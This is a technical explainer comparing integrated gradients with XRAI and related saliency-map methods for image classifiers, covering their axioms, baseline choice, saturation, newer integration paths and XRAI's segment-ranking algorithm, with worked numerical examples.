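# Integrated gradients and area-based saliency methods: how they compare and when to prefer each

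## What the two kinds of explanation compute

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an image contributed to a neural network's prediction. Engineers use saliency maps to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or to detect one that relies on something irrelevant. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In medicine, a map may help a doctor see which part of a scan led to an automated diagnosis.

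Two well-known methods for making such a map come from Google. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG), which scores each pixel. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) builds on IG but scores patches of the image. For the same photograph, IG may produce a scatter of bright dots and XRAI a few solid shapes. Which map to believe depends on what each method computes.

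### From a score to a map

An image classifier is a function whose input is a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and whose output is a score for every class it can recognise, such as "goldfinch" or "fireboat". For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common size, the list has 150,528 entries. A last step called the softmax usually turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. $F(x)$ denotes the score of one chosen class on the image $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A saliency map is an attempt to measure how much each $x_i$ contributed to $F(x)$.

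An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to the model's output, and the map displays all the attributions as an image. Sundararajan and colleagues add up each pixel's attributions for the three colour channels before drawing the map.

Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of attributions would fit a single prediction, because there are many unknown attributions and only one prediction to constrain them. Each method therefore needs further assumptions to choose one set. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine popular methods applied to the same photograph of a bird, and the resulting maps differ widely.

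Most of them start from the gradient. The gradient for pixel value $x_i$, written $\partial F / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned gradients into a map by computing them at the image, keeping the largest absolute value among each pixel's three channels, and displaying the result. This map takes little compute, but it describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. If the score for "goldfinch" has already levelled off near 1, making a feather slightly yellower changes almost nothing, so the gradient at the feather is close to zero even if the feather was what raised the score.

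IG gets around this by measuring contributions against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images the usual choice is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal here to how people assign blame: to say that something caused an outcome is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The method then moves in a straight line from the black image $x'$ to the real one $x$, which amounts to turning up the brightness of the photograph from nothing to full. It collects the gradients along the way:

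$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A pixel value's attribution is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by the difference between the value and its baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps.

A toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, illustrates this. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map would give $x$ no credit. IG with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying that average of one half by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

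That match is no accident. IG has a property called completeness: the attributions always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

If the black image scores near zero, as it should, the attributions divide the input image's score among the pixels. Completeness also helps check the calculation. If the attributions don't roughly add up to the difference in score, the sum has too few steps.

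A path method accumulates gradients along some path from a baseline to the input. IG is the path method that uses a straight line, a choice its inventors defend with a set of axioms.

### Two senses of "integral"

XRAI uses an image-segmentation algorithm to divide the image into overlapping segments, which are connected groups of similar pixels. It averages the IG attributions inside each segment and ranks the segments from highest average to lowest.

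Any method that sums or averages pixel attributions over segments counts as an area-based method, and XRAI is the main example. Its name invites a confusion. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* expands it as "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", so both methods have an integral in their names, and the two integrals run over different things. In IG, the pixel stays fixed and the integral runs over a series of images, from black to the full photograph. The area integral in XRAI keeps to one image and runs over the pixels in a patch. Leaving aside how the algorithm deals with overlaps, the score of a segment $s$ with $|s|$ pixels is

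$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The IG attribution sits inside the sum. XRAI therefore does both kinds of adding up, first along the path and then across the patch.

Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the class being explained is "cat". Positive and negative attributions are mixed together at the pixel level, but their sum is positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside a box around the dog. Someone looking at the pixel map has to estimate these sums by eye.

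Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions over the whole image, but it doesn't guarantee that the sum over the cat equals the change in score from adding the cat to an empty picture. Kapishnikov and colleagues reason roughly this way when they motivate XRAI. However, the attributions of the cat's pixels come from a path on which the dog brightens at the same time, and the two can interact. XRAI also divides by area and lets segments overlap, so its segment scores don't add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. They are good for ranking segments within one image. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which used XRAI to explain why a model predicted that a button looked tappable, warns against comparing XRAI values between examples and adds that a summary by region can leave out details that IG would show.

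So the choice between IG and XRAI is a choice between two ways of reading gradients. It is not a choice between gradients and something else. Google Cloud itself describes XRAI as a method that redistributes IG attributions to segmented regions. Both need a network whose gradients a program can compute, and errors in the IG attributions carry over into the segment scores unless the averaging cancels them. Scattered errors may well cancel. An error that affects a whole patch won't: with a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and so gets an attribution of exactly zero, and the average over a black beetle is still zero. (XRAI adds a white baseline for this reason.)

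### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Comparisons of IG and XRAI usually include a few other methods, such as plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer of the network, typically the last convolutional one, where units respond to things like object parts but still roughly preserve position. In VGG, a standard image network, that layer is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels across in a 224-pixel image. Grad-CAM maps look smooth and patchy, a little like XRAI's, but their patches come from the network's grid, whereas XRAI's segments tend to follow the edges in the photograph. Deng and colleagues place Grad-CAM in the same mathematical family as IG.

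Occlusion methods need no access to the model's structure, weights or gradients, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image, ran the classifier again at each position, and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top prediction to "tennis ball". The technique is slow because the network must run once for every position of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave maps very similar to occlusion maps with several orders of magnitude less computation.

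### Three different questions about a map

People call a saliency map "good" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement over IG and XRAI comes from confusing those senses.

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well a map identifies the features that change the model's output. The usual test borrows from occlusion. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), for instance, hides patches of the image in the order the map ranks them and tracks the model's confidence as it does so. A fall in confidence is hard to interpret, because it may come from hiding an important feature or only from giving the model an image full of holes, unlike anything in its training data.

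A saliency method is stable if its maps stay the same when they should. Its repeatability is the similarity of its maps for two models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. Its reproducibility is the similarity of its maps for two different architectures trained on the same data. Researchers often measure both with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images are and equals 1 for identical images. A map should also change when the model changes completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a weight randomization test for this, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If the map hardly changes, it can't contain much information about what the network learned.

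Localization is the overlap between the map and a human-drawn outline of the object or lesion. It is the easiest of the three to measure, but it doesn't directly measure what the model relies on.

A map can score well on localization without any fidelity to the classifier, as an example from chest X-rays shows. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged the boxes that marked pneumonia in their training and validation images into a single blurry mask. They then scored this mask against every test image as if it were a saliency map. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a localization measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.465. Seven of the eight real saliency methods did worse, including IG, and only XRAI did better, at 0.519. Presumably the mask does so well because lungs sit in about the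 same place in most chest X-rays. It has no fidelity because it was made without a classifier and would stay the same if someone swapped the network for another or scrambled its weights.

A correct map can also score poorly on localization. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf in which IG marks some of the leaf as well as the insect. If the network used the leaf as evidence, the map is correct, but marking the leaf lowers its localization score. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating better localization as evidence that a map is more faithful to the network.

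### Why the dispute is about images

IG works on any input for which a network has gradients. Its inventors applied it to molecules and to written questions, where it picked out "how many" as the sign that the answer should be a number. XRAI needs features that an algorithm can group by similarity, such as similarity in colour. Other kinds of data could in principle meet that requirement, but Google Cloud offers XRAI only for images, while it offers IG for both images and tables.

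Software is not the only reason for this. People can reason about a word or a column in a table, such as a person's age, but not about a single pixel, which rarely matters much by itself. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding with a sensitivity probe* (2021), on networks that search telescope images, reports that one pixel has a negligible effect on the classification, so the masks had to cover larger regions for the maps to be meaningful.

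Adding up attributions is uncontroversial in itself. In their chemistry example, Sundararajan and colleagues summed IG over all the pairs of atoms with a bond between them and found that these made up 46% of the prediction score, against −3% for all the other pairs. Chemical bonds define these groups. A photograph has no comparable groups, so a segmentation algorithm has to draw the boundaries, which it does from the colours in the picture, without reference to the network whose prediction needs explaining.

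## The case for attributing a prediction to single pixels

Integrated gradients scores each pixel separately, so it doesn't need boundaries between regions. Its defenders count that as an advantage, but their main argument for the method is mathematical. Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for a way to judge attribution methods by experiment. When a map looked wrong, no test they could think of showed whether the fault lay with the attribution method, the network, or the altered images used in the test. So they listed properties that any reasonable method should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them all.

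### The axioms

The axiom of sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network's output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. IG satisfies this axiom, but plain gradients violate it in the toy network from earlier, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, because the function is flat at the input $x = 2$. Real networks have many such flat stretches, partly because many of them are built with the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$.

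Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their insides differ. Anything computed from the gradient of the output with respect to the input passes, because that gradient depends only on the function. Two rival methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail. Both pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, and both replace gradients with ratios of finite differences, so as to step over the flat stretches. Gradients combine across layers by the chain rule, but finite differences in general don't, so the result depends on how the engineer arranged the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of networks:

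$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function, and both output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation divide that 1 between the features differently for $f$ than for $g$. IG with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output stays at 0 for the first half and rises over the second half, where the gradients are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Each feature's attribution is therefore half its distance from the baseline, multiplied by its gradient in the second half.

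Completeness, the property that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score as the image brightens from the baseline to the full photograph. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

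Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG attributions. Commonly used networks have corners where the gradient doesn't exist, but these are rare enough not to affect the integral. Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for all the others, so that feature receives the whole change in $F$.

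A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point of the line, so it uses $m$ evenly spaced ones:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the toy network with 20 steps, the points are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at the nine points below 1, and 0 at the other eleven if we follow the usual software convention for the corner at exactly 1. The sum is $2 \times 9/20 = 0.9$. The output rose by 1, so by completeness the sum is 0.1 too low. More steps reduce the error, and 300 of them give 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a translation network so nonlinear that it needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

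### Do the axioms single out IG?

Other methods could satisfy these three axioms, so Sundararajan and colleagues add more. Linearity requires that if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature that the output doesn't depend on. They cite a theorem by Eric Friedman (2004) about dividing the cost of a project among its participants, and conclude that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They choose the straight-line path because of symmetry, which requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The straight line is the only path that guarantees this for every network.

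*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for an image classifier, where brightening a pixel may well lower the score for "goldfinch".

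For example, take $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. Let the path go once around the unit square, from $(0, 0)$ through $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ back to the start, and then through $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Accumulating gradients along this path gives −1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method is linear, ignores dummy features and depends only on the function. But it gives $x_1$ a negative attribution, even though raising either feature never lowers the output within the square.

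Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such paths with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which every feature moves only towards its input value. They prove this for smooth functions and extend it, under a technical condition, to networks with ReLUs.

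IG isn't the only sensible average. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, so it gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is that it takes too much computation. An image of 10,000 pixels has 10,000 factorial orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Lundstrom and colleagues, citing Lerma and Lucas (2021), add that other single paths also satisfy all the axioms and are easy to construct, although none is as simple as the straight line.

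Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that uses IG to measure how strongly a network's hidden layers influence each other, proposes a different axiom. The units of a hidden layer are only one possible choice of axes, so the post requires attributions to behave sensibly when the axes rotate. If one axis points exactly along the layer's current state, that axis should get all the credit. The post argues that only the straight-line path meets this condition. Its proof starts from Friedman's theorem and so presumably needs the same repair. The argument is also weaker for photographs, because pixels are natural axes. One commenter rejects completeness as unnecessary, and the reply is that numbers without some limit on their total hardly count as attributions.

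The axioms are still useful for choosing a method. They exclude plain gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, and IG is the simplest method that remains, which is a good reason to try it first. The axioms give less reason to believe a particular map, because they hold for any baseline, including a bad one.

### What a segment average would lose

A pixel map has the image's full resolution, and its attributions can be positive or negative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. IG marked a few small spots that looked like lesions, with positive attributions around the edge of each lesion and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network was responding to the boundary. A segment covering the whole lesion would have averaged the two and hidden the pattern. A segmentation algorithm might have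 separated the edge from the inside, but only if their colours differed enough.

Pixel attributions also let the user choose a region afterwards to suit the question, without relying on a segmentation algorithm. Lundstrom and colleagues took a photograph of two traffic lights, drew a box around the right-hand one, and ranked neurons by their contribution to the IG attributions inside the box. Switching off the top 1% of these neurons in one layer moved the attributions to the left-hand light and raised the network's confidence from 0.981 to 0.996. When they ranked the neurons by their contribution to the whole image instead, switching off the top 1% scattered the attributions and lowered the confidence to 0.939.

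Outside images, the exact values IG assigns to individual words and atoms have exposed faults that a person could then check. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule got identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

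### Black objects and the choice of baseline

With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel zero attribution, so its map of a black beetle on a pale leaf can highlight only the leaf and any reflections on the beetle's shell. Lundstrom and colleagues raise the same problem for a network that recognises blackbirds. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows it in a photograph of black jets, where IG treats the jets as unimportant and leaves stray marks outside their outlines.

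Integrated gradients assigns zero to the black beetle's pixels because it explains the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for a black image, and those pixels are the same in both. The zero is correct for that comparison, but few people have it in mind when they ask why a network classified a photograph as a beetle.

A white baseline has the same problem with white objects. XRAI averages the maps from a black and a white baseline, so no colour is guaranteed zero attribution. Expected gradients (Erion and colleagues, 2021) draws a photograph at random from the training data, computes IG with that photograph as the baseline, repeats this many times and averages the maps. At most positions on the beetle, the drawn photographs won't be black, so the beetle can receive credit. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the method keeps a form of completeness, in which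 the attributions sum to the score minus the average score of the baselines.

Using training photographs as baselines is in tension with the original idea of a baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to contain no signal at all. They warn that a score near zero isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and using that picture as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attributions. Every training photograph contains signal, so expected gradients relies on the signals of many photographs averaging out. Its map also addresses a different question, which is why this image scores higher than typical training images do.

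A different path from the same black image can help only if some black pixels brighten along the way and then darken again. On a monotone path, a pixel that starts and ends black never changes, so it gets zero attribution. Together with the repaired theorem, this means that for smooth functions, every method with a fixed black baseline that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity gives black pixels zero attribution. Fixing the beetle problem therefore requires changing the baseline or giving up one of these axioms.

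### Saturation comes back

IG's inventors presented it as a fix for saturation, in which the score flattens and gradients at the finished image become uninformative. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested how well it works. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and found where on each image's straight-line path the score had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, a common image network, this point was on average 28% of the way along. They then computed separate attributions for the parts of the path before and after it.

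The later stretch covers most of the line and only a tenth of the rise in score, yet the total size of its attributions, ignoring signs, was on average 2.5 times that of the earlier stretch. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the sum, and large positive and negative attributions can cancel. The full IG map also resembled the map from the later stretch (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) more than the map from the earlier one (0.63). IG includes the informative gradients, but it adds a larger quantity of uninformative ones.

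Their remedy, Split IG, stops the integral at the 90% point. To test it, Miglani and colleagues blanked out pixels from the highest-ranked down, then from the lowest-ranked up, and measured the gap between the two effects on the output. A wider gap means a better ranking. The gap was 0.284 with Split IG and 0.249 with ordinary IG for Inception-v3, and 0.142 and 0.128 for VGG-19. The Split IG maps also changed less when they added slight noise to the image. These improvements are modest, but the change takes very little work, and its only drawback is that the attributions now account for 90% of the rise instead of all of it.

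A related choice is whether to explain the raw score or the probability after the softmax. The softmax multiplies the gradient by roughly $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the class. This suppresses the gradients late in the path if $p$ ends up close to 1, but much less if $p$ levels off at, say, one half.

### Where the grain comes from, and three ways to reduce it

Saturation also helps to explain the speckle in IG maps. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that the gradient along the straight line was an order of magnitude larger than the rate at which the score changed. Most of the gradient therefore points in directions other than the one in which the image is changing, and many of the pixels it involves have nothing to do with the class. These stray gradients are similar from step to step, so they do not cancel over the length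 of the line, and pixels in an empty background build up attributions.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. Speckles that depend on the exact pixel values tend to average out, leaving the attributions that all the copies share. Captum, a widely used software library, offers this as its "noise tunnel", and *No Masks Needed* (2025) credits it with more stable maps. With 50 copies, the computation takes 50 times as long. The attributions now sum to the average score of the noisy copies minus the baseline's score, and that average may differ from the photograph's score.

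Guided IG changes the path instead:

1. Start from the black image and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that haven't yet reached their final brightness, select the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring signs.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values and record the attributions they collect.
4. Repeat until the image is complete.

Each pixel therefore moves when the score is relatively insensitive to it, so an irrelevant pixel is less likely to pick up a large attribution by accident. Completeness still holds, because it holds for any path. Kapishnikov and colleagues report better results than related methods in nearly every experiment. But linearity generally fails, because the path now depends on the network and a weighted sum of two networks has its own path. The steps must also run one after another, whereas IG can compute all of its gradients for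 an image at once. Because every pixel moves only towards its final value, the pixels of a black beetle still get zero attribution with a black baseline.

Blur IG (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) replaces the black image with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it step by step. Blur is perhaps a more natural kind of missing information than darkness, and the user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour. The beetle's pixels begin as a mixture of beetle and leaf, so they change as the picture sharpens and can receive attribution. But sharpening changes edges most, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, found that Blur IG's maps tend to trace the object's outline.

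### Newer paths

Researchers are still proposing new paths. Kim and colleagues' Spectral IG keeps the black baseline but adds the photograph's broad structure before its detail. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by how much of the picture each accounts for. The large patterns tend to contain the main shapes, and the small ones texture and noise. Spectral IG fades in the large patterns first, with some overlap. With full overlap, all the patterns fade in together and the method is identical to IG.

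Kim and colleagues scored each map by how much confidence the network gains when the top-ranked pixels are added first, minus how much it keeps when they are removed first. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18 network, Spectral IG scored 0.342, Blur IG 0.312 and IG 0.159. Spectral IG also led on ImageNet with the two other networks they tried. On photographs of pets with ResNet-18, Blur IG scored 0.546 and Spectral IG 0.521. Spectral IG takes only about 16% longer than IG, which makes it the most practical of the recent proposals. Its partial sums can also brighten a black pixel temporarily, so black objects needn't get zero attribution, but the path is then no longer monotone and the method loses non-decreasing positivity. A small trial on text found no benefit from the coarse-to-fine order, which isn't surprising, since the method depends on large patterns in the grid being meaningful.

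Salek and Enguehard use the network's gradients to choose a path from the black image to the photograph that avoids regions where the gradients are large. For images, a program starts with the straight line and repeatedly adjusts its points to avoid large gradients while staying close to the line. On 100 photographs, hiding the pixels this method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than hiding those IG ranked highest, with a summary score of 0.27 against 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. The method also marks the black jets that IG misses. However, it takes about 14 minutes per image where IG takes a second, and the size of the gain is uncertain because the test used so few images and reported no confidence intervals.

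Their theoretical argument is less convincing. Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom that forbids cancellation by requiring the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is the path of least resistance. A linear function is a counterexample. For $f = 2x_1 - x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, every path attributes 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The absolute values add up to 3 but the output changes by 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. It is also unclear whether satisfying the axiom is desirable. When a dog in the picture counts against the class "cat", a correct map has negative attributions on the dog, and these should cancel part of the cat's positive attributions.

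*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) represents the absence of information as a prediction that gives every class the same probability, rather than as a baseline image. Starting from the photograph, the algorithm changes the image in small steps so that the prediction approaches equal probabilities by the shortest route, as measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. It computes the attributions from the gradients along this path, and they account for the change in score between the photograph and the final image.

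FRInGe's clearest gain is on a test of whether attribution sizes match the changes in the network's confidence as pixels appear. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for IG and 0.577 for Blur IG, and it had the highest average of the eleven methods on five of six networks. On a test that considers only the order of the pixels, Blur IG did better than FRInGe, scoring 0.563 to 0.492 on ResNet-18, though Martino and Tschiatschek point out that their test also blurs images and may favour Blur IG. FRInGe's maps were less sensitive than IG's to small changes in the image on only two of the six networks.

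Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but draw the baseline at random from the points along it. They prove that averaging over these baselines is the same as weighting the gradients in ordinary IG. If all the points are equally likely, the weight grows from 0 at the black image to 1 at the photograph. They calculate that this cuts the variance from noisy gradients to a third. That figure overstates the benefit, because where the true gradient is constant along the line, the weights halve the attribution but leave 58% of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise grows relative to the signal. The weights are also largest near the photograph, where Miglani and colleagues found the saturated gradients.

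### Do the repairs make areas unnecessary?

One reason to average attributions over segments is to reduce noise, but repairs to integrated gradients weaken that reason. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue this in the Guided IG paper, where they class XRAI's averaging as a treatment for symptoms because it dilutes outlying pixels after the integration path has produced them. If a better path produces fewer outliers, there is less noise to average out.

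Yet the better paths work partly because they rely on the same assumption as XRAI, that neighbouring pixels belong together. Blur IG and Spectral IG both introduce large shapes before fine detail. FRInGe includes two terms that keep its images and its steps smooth across neighbouring pixels. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed both terms but kept the same geometry, the maps scored worse on matching the network's confidence and on ranking the pixels. These pixel methods in effect provide some of the grouping that segments do, but without hard borders.

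How these maps compare with XRAI's is an open question, because Kim and colleagues, Salek and Enguehard, and Martino and Tschiatschek all tested their methods against other ways of scoring pixels but not against XRAI. The two approaches can also be combined, since a program can average Guided IG or Spectral IG over segments as easily as it averages IG. Even with a noise-free pixel map, the viewer would still have to add up the cat's positive and negative attributions by eye.

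## The case for adding up attributions over areas

XRAI adds up pixel attributions over regions, which viewers of a pixel map have to do themselves. Kapishnikov and colleagues' main argument for this is that the IG attribution of a single pixel is unreliable, and that the total over a larger region is more reliable. They also give readability as a reason, citing earlier work which found that people understand regions more easily than pixels.

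### How XRAI ranks segments

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Segment the photograph six times with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which merges neighbouring groups of pixels when their colours differ little. A scale setting controls the size of the segments, and XRAI uses the values 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200.
2. Drop any segment smaller than 20 pixels, and widen the others by 5 pixels.
3. Compute IG once from a black baseline and once from a white one, and average the two maps.
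4. Start with an empty mask. For each segment, average the attributions of those pixels that the mask doesn't yet cover. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask.
5. Repeat step 4 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

If $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $M$ is the mask so far, the score of segment $s$ in step 4 is

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i,$$

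where $s \setminus M$ means the pixels of $s$ outside the mask. A pixel's rank is the round in which the mask first covered it. To see the most important 3% of the image, the user stops when the mask reaches 3% of the area. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the mask covered one bird at 3% and both at 10%.

Step 2 widens the segments because their boundaries tend to run along edges in the picture, and the attributions on either side of a thin edge often belong together. This lowers the resolution. A patch of 4 by 5 pixels, about the smallest that is kept, grows to roughly 190 pixels if the widening applies on every side. In the retina photographs, a thin segment along the positive edge of a small lesion would spread over much of the lesion's negative inside.

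The two baselines in step 3 stop black pixels from getting an automatic zero. With brightness running from 0 to 1, and $\bar g_i$ standing for the average gradient along each line, the combined attribution is

$$A_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[x_i\, \bar g_i^{\text{ black}} + (x_i - 1)\, \bar g_i^{\text{ white}}\Big].$$

Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that a pixel's distances from black and from white always sum to 1, and conclude that every pixel has an equal chance of contributing. But the factor $x_i - 1$ is never positive, so the two terms can cancel. In a linear model the two average gradients are equal, and the formula reduces to $(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\, \bar g_i$, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel. In a real network the gradients differ between the two lines, so the cancellation is rarely exact. Even so, adding the white baseline lets black objects receive attribution but partly cancels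 the attribution of grey ones.

### Six pixels

Suppose an image has six pixels with attributions 0.30, −0.28, 0.02, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.14. Segment L contains pixels 1 to 3, R contains pixels 4 to 6, and M contains pixels 3 and 4. The table shows each segment's average over the pixels that the mask doesn't yet cover.

| Round | L | R | M | Added to the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 0.070 | R |
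| 2 | 0.013 | – | 0.020 | M |
| 3 | 0.010 | – | – | L |

After the first round, the mask covers pixel 4, so M's average drops to the score of pixel 3 alone. In the last round, L has only pixels 1 and 2 left, which average 0.01. The order is R, M, L, so pixel 1 comes last even though it has the highest score of the six.

If the large difference between pixels 1 and 2 is noise, the algorithm is right to ignore it, and pixel 1 belongs where it is. But if the network responds to the contrast between the two pixels, as it seemed to do at the edges of the lesions, the algorithm has discarded the most informative part of the map.

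*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), which groups features such as genes, notes that group totals preserve completeness if the groups don't overlap and together contain every feature. For other groupings, it rescales the totals. XRAI's segments overlap heavily, but the pieces they newly cover don't. In the example, multiplying each winning average by the number of new pixels gives 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.40, the same as the sum of the six attributions. These totals account for the whole change in output as long as the mask ends up covering the whole image.

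XRAI ranks regions by their average attribution, though Kapishnikov and colleagues partly justify the ranking by arguing that the region with the more positive sum should matter more to the classifier. Ranking by average and ranking by sum can give different results. Suppose a snowfield covers 10,000 pixels with an attribution of 0.0001 each, for a total of 1, and a husky's muzzle covers 100 pixels with 0.005 each, for a total of 0.5. XRAI ranks the muzzle first because its average is higher. That is sensible if the aim is to fit as much attribution as possible into a small area, but less sensible if the user wants to know whether the network relies on snow.

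An older version of the rule scores a segment by the average attribution over the whole mask after adding it. Kapishnikov and colleagues used this version for their published results, but say that the version above can do better. The older version tends to favour small additions. If the mask has three pixels averaging 0.12, adding one pixel with an attribution of 0 gives a new average of 0.09, while adding three pixels that average 0.05 gives 0.085. The older version therefore adds the pixel with zero attribution first.

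### An essential pixel with zero attribution

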